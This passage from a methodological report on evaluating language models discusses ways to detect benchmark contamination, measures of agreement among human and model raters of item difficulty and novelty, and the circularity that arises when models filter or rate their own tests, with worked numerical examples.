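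Only two of the three methods, the web search and the guessing test, rank the categories in the order STEM, professional, social sciences, humanities, though Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that all three do. One more flagged question in the social sciences would have changed the order for the web search. The rewording test, which included no social sciences, gave a different order. With indirect descriptions, accuracy fell by an average of 9.0 points in the three STEM subjects, about 11 in the two humanities subjects and 19.8 in law, the only professional subject.

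The rates of 13.8% and 72.5% are also far apart. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the gap to training data that a web search can't reach, but false alarms could explain it equally well. If the guessing test flagged every seen question and about 68% of unseen ones, it would flag 72.5% of a set in which 13.8% had been seen. A false-alarm rate that high is possible because a fluent reader can often supply a missing word, and a chemist can often think of a plausible wrong option. The audit compares the rates with those of random guessing, which are close to zero. To measure false alarms, it needed to run the same test on new questions that no model had seen.

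DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a technical fault. Its accuracy of 29.2% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In the guessing test, it reproduced no option or word exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches. The audit interprets this as the model remembering concepts but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program mishandled the model's long replies, which would make exact matches impossible and partial ones easy.

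The best way to check whether the two methods agree would be to see if the guessing test flagged the 71 questions flagged by the search more often than it flagged the others. The audit does not report this, so it gives no good reason to conclude that the model had seen any particular question.

### Memorised questionnaires

Exposure matters even for personality questionnaires, which have no correct answers, because a model that has learned how researchers score a questionnaire can produce any profile on request. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

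| Task | Average | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's most important word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No figure for an unexposed model |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
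| Give the score for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose an answer that produces a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models are contaminated, but some of their tasks support this much more strongly than others. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can match "is talkative" to it without having seen the questionnaire. Similarly, the scoring tasks require some understanding of the trait and the scale, but not necessarily exposure to the questionnaire.

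Writing an item from its number is much better evidence that a model has seen it, because the number gives no clue to the content. On this task, the average model scored no better than a general description of the trait would. GPT-5 did considerably better, and also supplied twice as many missing words as the average model. The study therefore gives good evidence that GPT-5 had seen at least some of the items, and much weaker evidence that most of the other models had.

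### Min-K% Prob

An evaluator who can read token probabilities can test an item's text without asking the model to generate anything. One such test, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the K% least likely tokens in a text. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities. The two invented questions below are ten tokens long and K is 20, so only the two least likely tokens in each count.

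| | Token probabilities | Two lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 0.02, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.05, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.02, 0.05 | −3.45 |
| Question B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | −1.61 |

Both questions have a perplexity of about 3, but B's score is closer to zero, so by this test B is more likely to have been in the training data.

The best evidence on such scores comes from a randomized experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. For new documents inserted once, scores that use only the model's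 own probabilities, such as Min-K% Prob, had AUROCs within 0.07 of chance.

Comparing the model with a copy trained without the inserted documents raised the AUROC to 0.77, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents still caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. If a model had seen 150 of the 300 science questions, a test this accurate would flag about six of them, along with one or two of the unseen ones. More elaborate scoring, with a separate threshold for each source, caught 31% of the seen documents. Benchmark questions are much shorter than most of these documents, so each one provides less evidence.

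Training exposure is much easier to detect when a text was repeated or when texts are tested as a group. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data several times, the comparison began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. For documents inserted once, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had been trained on the group. An evaluator may therefore be able to show that a model saw a benchmark without being able to identify which items it saw.

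### When seen and unseen items differ in other ways

Many tests of these methods have used seen and unseen texts from different periods. As *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) explains, the popular test set WikiMIA counts Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen, so a detector can do well on it by picking up on dates and recent events. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that never used the model beat the published detection methods on several such test sets.

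Topic can mislead a detector in the same way. In the OLMo experiment, training on the inserted scientific papers also made other scientific papers more probable, including ones the model had never seen. These other papers gained an average of 0.042 nats per token, and inserting a paper added only 0.023 to its own gain. An evaluator who compared the model before and after training could easily conclude that it had seen a paper when it had only seen others like it.

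A difference in style between seen and unseen sentences can also make a test look more accurate. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exactly how often sentences from famous books appeared in the training data of two families of open models. On 12 very famous lines, a test based on loss had an AUROC of 0.83 when the unseen sentences were the same lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written prose in a different style. The model and the seen sentences were the same in both comparisons.

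Comparing an item with a copy that has one word changed is also imperfect. The model assigned the original a higher probability than the edited version in over 90% of pairs, but the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The gap was probably due to the author's better choice of word. An evaluator who tests a detector should match seen and unseen items by source, date, topic, style and length, and check that a classifier given only the text can't separate them.

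### Searching the training data

Finding the item in the training data is the most direct evidence of exposure. An exact search is fast but finds only identical text. Nik Khah notes that a curly quotation mark or a different line break prevents a match, and that a 140-word paragraph from a book usually has no exact matches even when the data contain many copies of the book.

To find reworded copies, the evaluator can search by meaning and ask a language model whether each of the closest passages is a rewording of the question. With five passages for each of the 300 science questions, this would take 1,500 calls. The prompt has to define what counts as a rewording, because a maths problem with new numbers may share its method with the original but not its answer. People should check a sample of the model's decisions.

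The search should include the data used after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, lists public datasets for this stage that overlap with benchmarks; for example, NuminaMath overlaps with the MATH benchmark. An item that the search doesn't find may still have been in training data that the developer did not publish, or in a passage that the search missed.

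### Scores on rewritten and newer items

The remaining approach looks for the effect of exposure on scores. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as a score higher than the model's results on a similar benchmark would predict. The similar benchmark can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different test of the same ability.

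Because the second benchmark may be easier or harder than the original, ConStat uses other models to estimate how scores on the two benchmarks are usually related. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. Other models with that score get about 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so ConStat estimates that contamination added 35 points. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had trained on benchmark items or reworded versions of them. It detected 98% of the models whose advantage should not carry over to new items, and 89% of those whose advantage should not carry over to new wording.

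Comparing a model's accuracy on original and reworded items can fail to detect exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks that each depended on a made-up fact, then trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The effect was largest for Gemma 4 31B on database tasks, where the advantage was 10.7 points with the original wording and 10.3 after rewording, so comparing only these two versions would have revealed almost no sign of exposure. With more thorough changes to the tasks, the advantage was still 5.6 points.

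A fall in score does not prove exposure either, because it may mean that developers trained the model for a particular format, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. The comparison also needs new items as difficult as the old ones, and writing them is not always possible. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the model scored 83.2% on the original items of CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and 85.1% on rewritten ones. This suggests that memorising the original items did little to raise its score. Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult variants were hard to make.

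### Labelling items as seen

For a single evaluated model, the evaluator should label each item "seen", "unseen" or "unknown". Two kinds of evidence justify "seen". The first is finding the item or a close variant in that model's training data. The second is that the model exactly completes a long or unusual hidden part of the item, provided that the same procedure almost never succeeds on similar items the model can't have seen.

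An item can be called "unseen" only if it was written after the model's training ended, or if a thorough search of the model's complete training data does not find it. A recent publication date is not enough. *Task Contamination* (2023) found signs that models had been exposed to some datasets released after the models' training data were collected, and suggests that the datasets' creators may have caused this by testing the models on them before release.

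Most items in a public benchmark will have the label "unknown" for a commercial model. A self-report, a Min-K% score or a correctly guessed option can help the evaluator decide which items to investigate, but should not change the label. Performance tests can't label individual items.

These labels apply only to the model they were made for. Across 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah found a Spearman correlation of only 0.15 between the number of copies of a sentence in one model family's training data and the number in the other's. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the first and ten times in the second, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in the first and fourteen in the second. The evaluator therefore needs separate labels for each evaluated model and for the rater, since a rater that has seen an item may rate it as easy.

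## Checking whether raters agree

A rating tells an evaluator little about an item if it changes for reasons unrelated to the item. Before comparing ratings with students' or models' results, the evaluator should run the same rater several times, reword the prompt, and try a different rater to see how much the ratings change. These checks measure what psychologists call test-retest, parallel-forms and inter-rater reliability, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models.

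Consistency between runs varies widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models judged the same chatbot answers three times. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61% of cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found much better consistency. For nine of twelve models, a single score was reliable enough by the usual standard, and the other three needed the average of two scores. Much of the remaining variation came from the sampling temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore makes ratings more repeatable, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Each model in the audit had its own consistent bias, which repeating the ratings does not remove.

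Rewording the prompt is a harder test, and GPT-4o did badly on it in the Brazilian study described earlier. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking consistency across prompts before comparing the model with people.

Evaluators should also ask for one rating per call. In *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026), Sadi, Naeem and colleagues had models rate the usability, layout and complexity of app screens in a single reply. One model's usability and layout ratings correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.74 for a rule-based scorer. If a model rates difficulty and novelty in the same reply, the first rating may similarly influence the second.

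### A rater who always scores one point higher

Suppose two raters score five items from 1 to 5, and the second always gives one point more than the first.

| Item | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 |

The raters put the items in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But they never give an item the same score, so their exact agreement is 0%.

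Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. The first rater gives a 2 to 40% of the items and the second to 20%, so both would give a 2 by chance 8% of the time. Adding 8% for a score of 3 and 4% for a score of 4 brings chance agreement to 20%. The raters never agree, so kappa is (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or −0.25, which means agreement is worse than chance.

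Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average disagreement between the raters to the average disagreement expected by chance. A two-point gap counts as twice as bad as a one-point gap with linear weights, and four times as bad with quadratic weights. Evaluators should say which weights they used, because the choice can change the result considerably. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two models' ratings of error severity had a weighted kappa of 0.29 with linear weights and 0.37 with quadratic weights.

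The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between items. *Metric Match* (2026) gives this formula for the absolute agreement of a single rater:

ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k/n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of raters, and each MS is a mean square, a measure of variation from a standard analysis of variance. In the example, MS_items is 2.6, MS_raters is 2.5 and MS_error is 0, so the ICC is 2.6 / (2.6 + 0.4 × 2.5), or 0.72. A second version, which measures consistency, leaves out the last term of the denominator, so constant differences between raters do not affect it.

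| Measure | Value for the five items |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.29 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 |

If the evaluator subtracted one point from each of the second rater's scores, all seven measures would be perfect. A large gap between the two versions of the ICC therefore suggests that the raters differ mainly in the overall level of their scores. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives a real example from October 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 rated the significance of 900 research ideas. The ICC was 0.48 for consistency but only 0.10 for absolute agreement. Claude's scores seem to have been the ones at a different level, because weighted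 kappa was 0.40 between the other two models and below 0.10 for both pairs that included Claude.

Such an offset matters only to an evaluator who uses the levels themselves and not just the order of the items.

### Rare categories

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. In *Gold vs. Translation* (October 2026), a study of translated benchmarks, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had three professional annotators judge whether questions required knowledge of a particular culture or region, with 100 questions per language.

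| | Danish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed | 84% | 83% |
| Average agreement between two annotators | 89% | 89% |
| Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The annotators agreed equally often in both languages, but kappa was much lower for Danish, where 277 of the 300 judgements were "yes". Two judgements drawn at random from that set would match about 86% of the time, so the annotators' 89% agreement is only slightly better than chance. The Swedish judgements were split more evenly, so random pairs would match only about half the time. Gwet's AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates, so it stays high for Danish.

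The low kappa is still informative. The published totals imply that at least one annotator answered "no" for 18 of the Danish questions, but all three did so for only two. The annotators therefore agreed about the typical questions but hardly at all about the exceptions. High overall agreement could hide the same problem from an evaluator who is mainly interested in the few items rated very hard.

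Language models also produce this pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models gave the same label almost every time in one category because they nearly always answered "false", but they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason. Evaluators should also report how many items each rater put in each category.

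There is no standard cut-off for an acceptable kappa. Papers use 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80, and *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 0.70 but says that this is not a universal threshold for validity. A value on one agreement measure also doesn't carry over to another, so the average r_WG of 0.86 between GPT-4o and people on ADeLe's scales doesn't mean that their kappa would be 0.86.

### Agreement on difficulty

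*Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, May 2026) has the largest set of difficulty labels from two models. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B assigned 10,004 English sentences to the six levels used for language learners, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced).

| Level | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 | 635 |
| A2 | 3,345 | 1,626 |
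| B1 | 2,899 | 4,014 |
| B2 | 3,230 | 3,293 |
| C1 | 29 | 436 |
| C2 | 1 | 0 |

These totals put an upper limit on how often the models gave a sentence the same label, though they don't show the actual rate. GPT-OSS-120B used A2 for 1,719 more sentences than Qwen3 did, and C2 for one more. At least 1,720 sentences (17%) must therefore have different labels, and kappa can't be higher than 0.76. The disagreement is greatest at the hard end of the scale. An evaluator reporting results for C1 and C2 would have 30 sentences with one rater and 436 with the other.

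Two human experts also labelled the sentences. Ehara's results imply that each model's label differed from one expert's for roughly half the sentences, and from the other's for roughly 55% to 65%. Many of these differences may be only one level.

Ehara used a small separate model to find the labels most likely to be disputed, by checking whether each label fitted the labels of similar sentences. For GPT-OSS-120B, the 20 most suspicious labels all differed from the experts' labels. Over the whole set, the method was only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61. It could help an evaluator decide which few ratings to recheck first, but it can't confirm that the rest are correct.

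For *ALIGNAgent*, a system that recommends study materials, Tokoli, Jaimes and Dina (2026) collected labels that would allow a direct comparison between people and models. Instructors of two computer science courses labelled every question easy, medium or hard, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's labels align closely with the instructors' intent, but its results don't support this. According to its caption, the table of results measures how well the whole system performed with each set of labels. If it measured agreement with the instructors, their own labels would have an accuracy of 100%, but the table gives 51% for one course and 59% for the other. The four sets of labels gave accuracies of 51% to 52% on the first course and 59% to 63% on the second, so the source of the labels made little difference. With only 14 and 11 students in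 the courses, a small difference would have been hard to detect.

People do not agree very well about difficulty either. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) found moderate correlations between professors' estimates and moderate to high correlations between those of two Gemini models. In the flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians had an average alpha of 0.60 when judging whether answers were correct, but only 0.21 when rating difficulty. Because the physicians and questions were the same, the lower agreement on difficulty is probably due more to the vagueness of the task than to carelessness.

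### Agreement on novelty

Models can agree fairly well about novelty when they have the same evidence. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 750 research ideas from 1 to 5. Each model received the same related papers with each idea. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.65, and weighted kappa for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.61 to 0.72.

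This agreement is not evidence that the ratings are right. The same paper tested GPT-5.6 models on RINoBench, a set of 277 ideas with reference scores for novelty. The models' ratings had Spearman correlations of only 0.17 to 0.21 with those scores. The reference scores contain errors, and the agreement was measured on different ideas, but the ratings agreed much less with the reference scores than with each other.

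In a much smaller check, three doctoral students rated 20 ideas. Their average rating correlated at 0.68 with the model's, while their individual ratings correlated with one another at only 0.42. Twenty ideas are too few to outweigh the RINoBench result. Experts also disagree about novelty in larger samples. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed expert ratings of 98 ideas on a ten-point scale. Two experts gave the same score only 20% of the time and came within one point of each other 49% of the time.

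### Evidence from related rating tasks

Three studies of other kinds of rating suggest what affects agreement, though none of them measured difficulty or novelty.

*LearnOpt* (Bose and Thomas, 2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, sort 74 Indian medical entrance questions into five types, such as recall and calculation. The models agreed on 68% of the questions (kappa 0.51, 95% interval about 0.35 to 0.67). Agreement was good for questions that ask which statement is false, a type that can be recognized from the wording. Most disagreements were about whether a question required applying one idea, combining two, or using a formula. Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on only 31% when given short summaries instead of the full questions, because raters who lack part of an item guess the rest differently.

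At the other extreme, seven models in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) classified the format of 1,097 laboratory tests, and every pair had a kappa above 0.9. Unlike the difficulty of a benchmark item, the format of a test is a matter of fact with defined categories.

Sadi and colleagues compared three models with a rule-based scorer on 15,000 app screens. Weighted kappa was below 0.15 in 17 of 18 comparisons. Removing constant offsets raised the average kappa only from 0.03 to 0.07, so most of the disagreement was about which screens were better. The study also shows why "within one point" is a poor standard for agreement on a five-point scale. Such agreement was never more than 4 percentage points above chance, and it was below chance in six of the 18 comparisons.

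### Different labels, same mistakes

The differing labels from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that strong models' difficulty ratings agree with one another more than with students' results. Li and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlations, which ignore differences in level. Even if GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 had put all 10,004 sentences in the same order, they would still have labeled 26% of them differently because their label totals differ.

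The five items above show how both findings can be true. Suppose students fail items A to E at rates of 55%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 70%. Both raters rank A as the easiest item, although only E is harder for students, so comparing the raters with each other would not reveal the mistake. The raters' Spearman correlation with each other is 1, even though they never give an item the same label, but each rater's correlation with the students' failure rates is 0.36.

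High agreement among models, whether on difficulty ratings or on the perplexity of scientific papers, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. It also does not show that models are better raters than people who agree less. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models agreed much more closely than three human examiners about the marks for 15 law essays. Most of the gap came from three disputed essays. Without them, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models' agreement on those three essays does not show that their marks were correct.

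### How unreliability limits a correlation

Random error in the ratings lowers their correlation with real difficulty, and so does random error in the measure of difficulty. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error, and the correlation between two equivalent sets of scores is an estimate of it. The effect on a correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the difficulty measure)

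| Reliability of ratings | Reliability of difficulty measure | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.70 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The second row roughly applies when several hundred students have answered every item. Xiong and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5's ratings of the US medical licensing items correlated at 0.44 with examinees' results. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.80, the correlation without any random error would be about 0.50. Random error would then explain only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, and the rest would come from the model's consistent mistakes.

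The limit can be much lower when the comparison is with people's opinions. With an alpha of 0.21, a single physician's difficulty rating could correlate at most about 0.46 with a perfect measure. The average of all ten physicians' ratings could reach about 0.85.

A method can correlate with experts' scores more strongly than the experts correlate with each other, because each expert's score contains random error that a perfect measure would not have. If two experts correlate at 0.37, a perfect measure would correlate at √0.37, or 0.61, with one expert and at about 0.73 with the average of two. *Navigating Ideation Space* reports that its method correlates at 0.37 with experts' average novelty scores and calls this close to the practical upper bound, because pairs of experts agree about that well. That bound is too low, and the method has plenty of room to improve.

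The result also depends on which reliability the evaluator uses. Ratings from two runs of the same prompt may correlate at 0.95, while ratings from two reasonable prompts correlate at only 0.70. The lower figure is the right one if the choice of prompt was arbitrary.

### When averaging helps

Averaging several ratings of an item cancels part of the random error. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.81 for one rater and 0.93 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. The gains shrink quickly as k grows, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgement 50 times, found little benefit beyond about 20 runs.

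Raters can share errors, so higher reliability does not guarantee a better match with real difficulty. Suppose each rater's ratings correlate with real difficulty at 0.50, and any two raters' ratings correlate at c. The average of k raters' ratings then correlates with real difficulty at 0.50 × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

| Correlation between raters | One rater | Average of 4 | Average of 10 | Unlimited number |
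|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (independent errors) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

When raters correlate at 0.90 with one another, averaging even an unlimited number of them is barely better than using one, because the average still contains every error they share. In the five-item example, the average of the two raters still ranks item A as the easiest. Ten runs of one model are likely to be close to the bottom row, so an evaluator collecting ten ratings per item should usually spread them over different prompts and model families.

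The raters also need to be of similar quality. If one rater correlates at 0.50 with real difficulty, another at 0.10, and the two correlate at 0.30 with each other, their average correlates with real difficulty at only 0.37. The second rater would have to reach at least 0.31 for the average to be more accurate than the first rater alone. This is probably why adding weaker models lowered the correlations in the study by Li and colleagues. Testing the raters on about 50 items of known difficulty would at least identify a very poor one.

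When raters use different parts of the scale, the evaluator should convert each rater's scores to ranks or to a common mean and spread before averaging them. Otherwise, a rater whose scores run from 1 to 5 will have far more influence on the average than one who gives only 2s and 3s. Missing ratings can also bias the average. If one rater scores all 300 science questions, and another, who scores one point high, rates only half of them, that half will look harder by half a point. Either every rater should rate every item, or the evaluator should use the items that all raters scored to estimate each rater's offset, then subtract it.

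## Avoiding circularity when models rate their own tests

A difficulty rating is circular if it depends on the evaluated model or a close relative of it. This can happen in four ways, each of which distorts the results differently.

| Route | What happens | Effect on the evaluated model's results |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The evaluator keeps items because the model failed them | Its score is too low compared with other models' scores |
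| Scaling | The model's answers help to set the difficulty scale | Its score is too low on "hard" items and too high on "easy" ones, with no change in the total |
| Self-rating | The model rates the items | Its score can be too low or too high at any level |
| Shared ancestry | The rater and the model share training data or a base model | As for self-rating, but usually weaker |

### Keeping the items a model failed

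Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving each of 300 science questions. An evaluator who wants a harder test runs A once and keeps the 150 or so questions it failed. If the evaluator reuses A's answers, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 50%, even though the models are equally good and the kept questions are no harder than the dropped ones. If A answers the kept questions again, independently of its first answers, it also scores about 50%.

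Real models don't fail purely at random, because some failures come from facts or methods they lack. Suppose instead that A always solves 100 of the questions, never solves another 100, and solves the remaining 100 half the time. It still solves 50% overall. It fails about 150 questions on the first run and solves about 25 of those, or 17%, on a second try.

| A's failures | A, answers reused | A, fresh attempts | B, with unrelated gaps | B, with the same gaps |
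|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chance | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Part chance, part stable gaps | 0% | 17% | 50% | 17% |
| All stable gaps | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Let p be A's chance of solving an item and q be B's, with both averaging 50% across all items. On the items A failed, A's expected score on fresh attempts is 0.5 − 2 × the variance of p, and B's is 0.5 − 2 × the covariance of p and q. Fresh attempts therefore remove the part of the gap between A and B caused by A's bad luck, but not the part caused by A's weaknesses.

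A's 17% accurately measures its performance on those 150 questions. But A looks worse than B only because the evaluator searched for gaps in A and not in B.

### Early filtering against models

Researchers used models to filter test items well before today's chatbots. SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two tests of common sense, used models to remove easy items. For ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, people tried to write items that a model would get wrong, and the model answered them as they wrote.

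Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how such filtering affects comparisons between models. They used AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

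Filtering with stronger models lowered nearly every model's scores. On MNLI, a dataset with three possible answers per item, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. This was partly noise, since most scores on the filtered MNLI items fell between 35% and 45%, close enough together that a few items can reorder the models.

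Models that shared a base model with the AFLite filter scored especially badly on the items it kept. Phang and colleagues had trained the evaluated models separately from the copies used for filtering, so the penalty must have come largely from weaknesses shared by models with the same base. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most disputed answers.

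A filter can also change what a test measures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove skills that the task requires but that the filtering model already has. If that model is good at arithmetic, a science test made of the questions it gets wrong will contain little arithmetic, and another model that can't do arithmetic will lose few marks for it.

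### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that used a filter of this kind. The organisers tried each submitted question on several leading models. A short-answer question went to human reviewers only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

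Eight models, including some that had been used as filters, then took the finished test. Their scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design", attribute the correct answers to noise, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The warning is justified. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the benchmark and have at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and failed everything else could score nearly 5%. Four of the eight models scored lower. Their low scores on new attempts also suggest that most of the failures that got questions through the filter came from stable gaps rather than bad luck.

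It is harder to say how much the filter distorted comparisons between models. Models that had not served as filters could have scored higher because the organisers had not selected questions against them, or because they were better. A fair comparison would need some questions that experts had approved without filtering.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also distorts measures of their confidence. Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence in its answers and found calibration errors of 73% to 89%, which they interpreted as a failure to recognise hard questions. But suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of ten answers and gets eight right, which is perfect calibration. A filter would keep only the two questions it got wrong, on which it looks badly overconfident. The models may well be overconfident, but this benchmark exaggerates this for any model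 used to filter it.

Filters also tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because these questions look hard even when they are easy. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and the filtering models fail 20% of the rest. The filter keeps all 30 bad questions and 194 good ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports about the same share in a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That is a small sample from one subject, and some of the errors would probably have occurred without a filter, since very hard questions are also hard to write correctly.

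### When a model's answers set the scale

Using the evaluated model's answers to estimate difficulty can introduce circularity even if the evaluator keeps every item. Suppose five models each have an independent 50% chance of solving each item, so all the items are equally difficult. If the evaluator calls an item hard when at least three of the five models fail it, each model will solve on average only 31% of the "hard" items and 69% of the others, because its own failures count toward the "hard" label.

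The distortion shrinks as the number of models grows. With 41 models and the same majority rule, the figures are 44% and 56%. If the evaluator counts only the other models' failures, the evaluated model solves 50% of each group, as it should.

An IRT fit has the same problem when it includes the evaluated model. The problem may be worse for RankLLM than for the Rasch model, because RankLLM gives extra weight to failures by strong models, and the evaluated model is often one of the strongest. The *LeanCat* difficulty score is based partly on five models' attempts, so using it to break down the results of one of those five would also be circular.

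### When a model rates its own test

Self-rating can bias results in either direction, depending on whether the model identifies what makes an item hard for it. The example at the start of the report shows both possibilities. The evaluated model solved 119 of the 125 science questions that a separate rater placed at levels 1 and 2, and 45 of the 80 at levels 4 and 5.

| Who rates the questions | Solved at levels 1–2 | Solved at levels 4–5 |
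|---|---|---|
| The separate rater | 95% | 56% |
| The evaluated model, which rates 20 of its failures at levels 4–5 as level 2 | 82% | 75% |
| The evaluated model, which rates 15 of its failures at level 3 as level 4 | 95% | 47% |

The model gives the same answers in all three rows, but its difficulty ratings differ. In the second row, it fails to detect a trap in 20 questions and rates them easy, then gets them wrong, so difficulty seems to have little effect on its results. In the third row, it correctly rates 15 questions as too hard for it, and its results seem to fall more steeply with difficulty.

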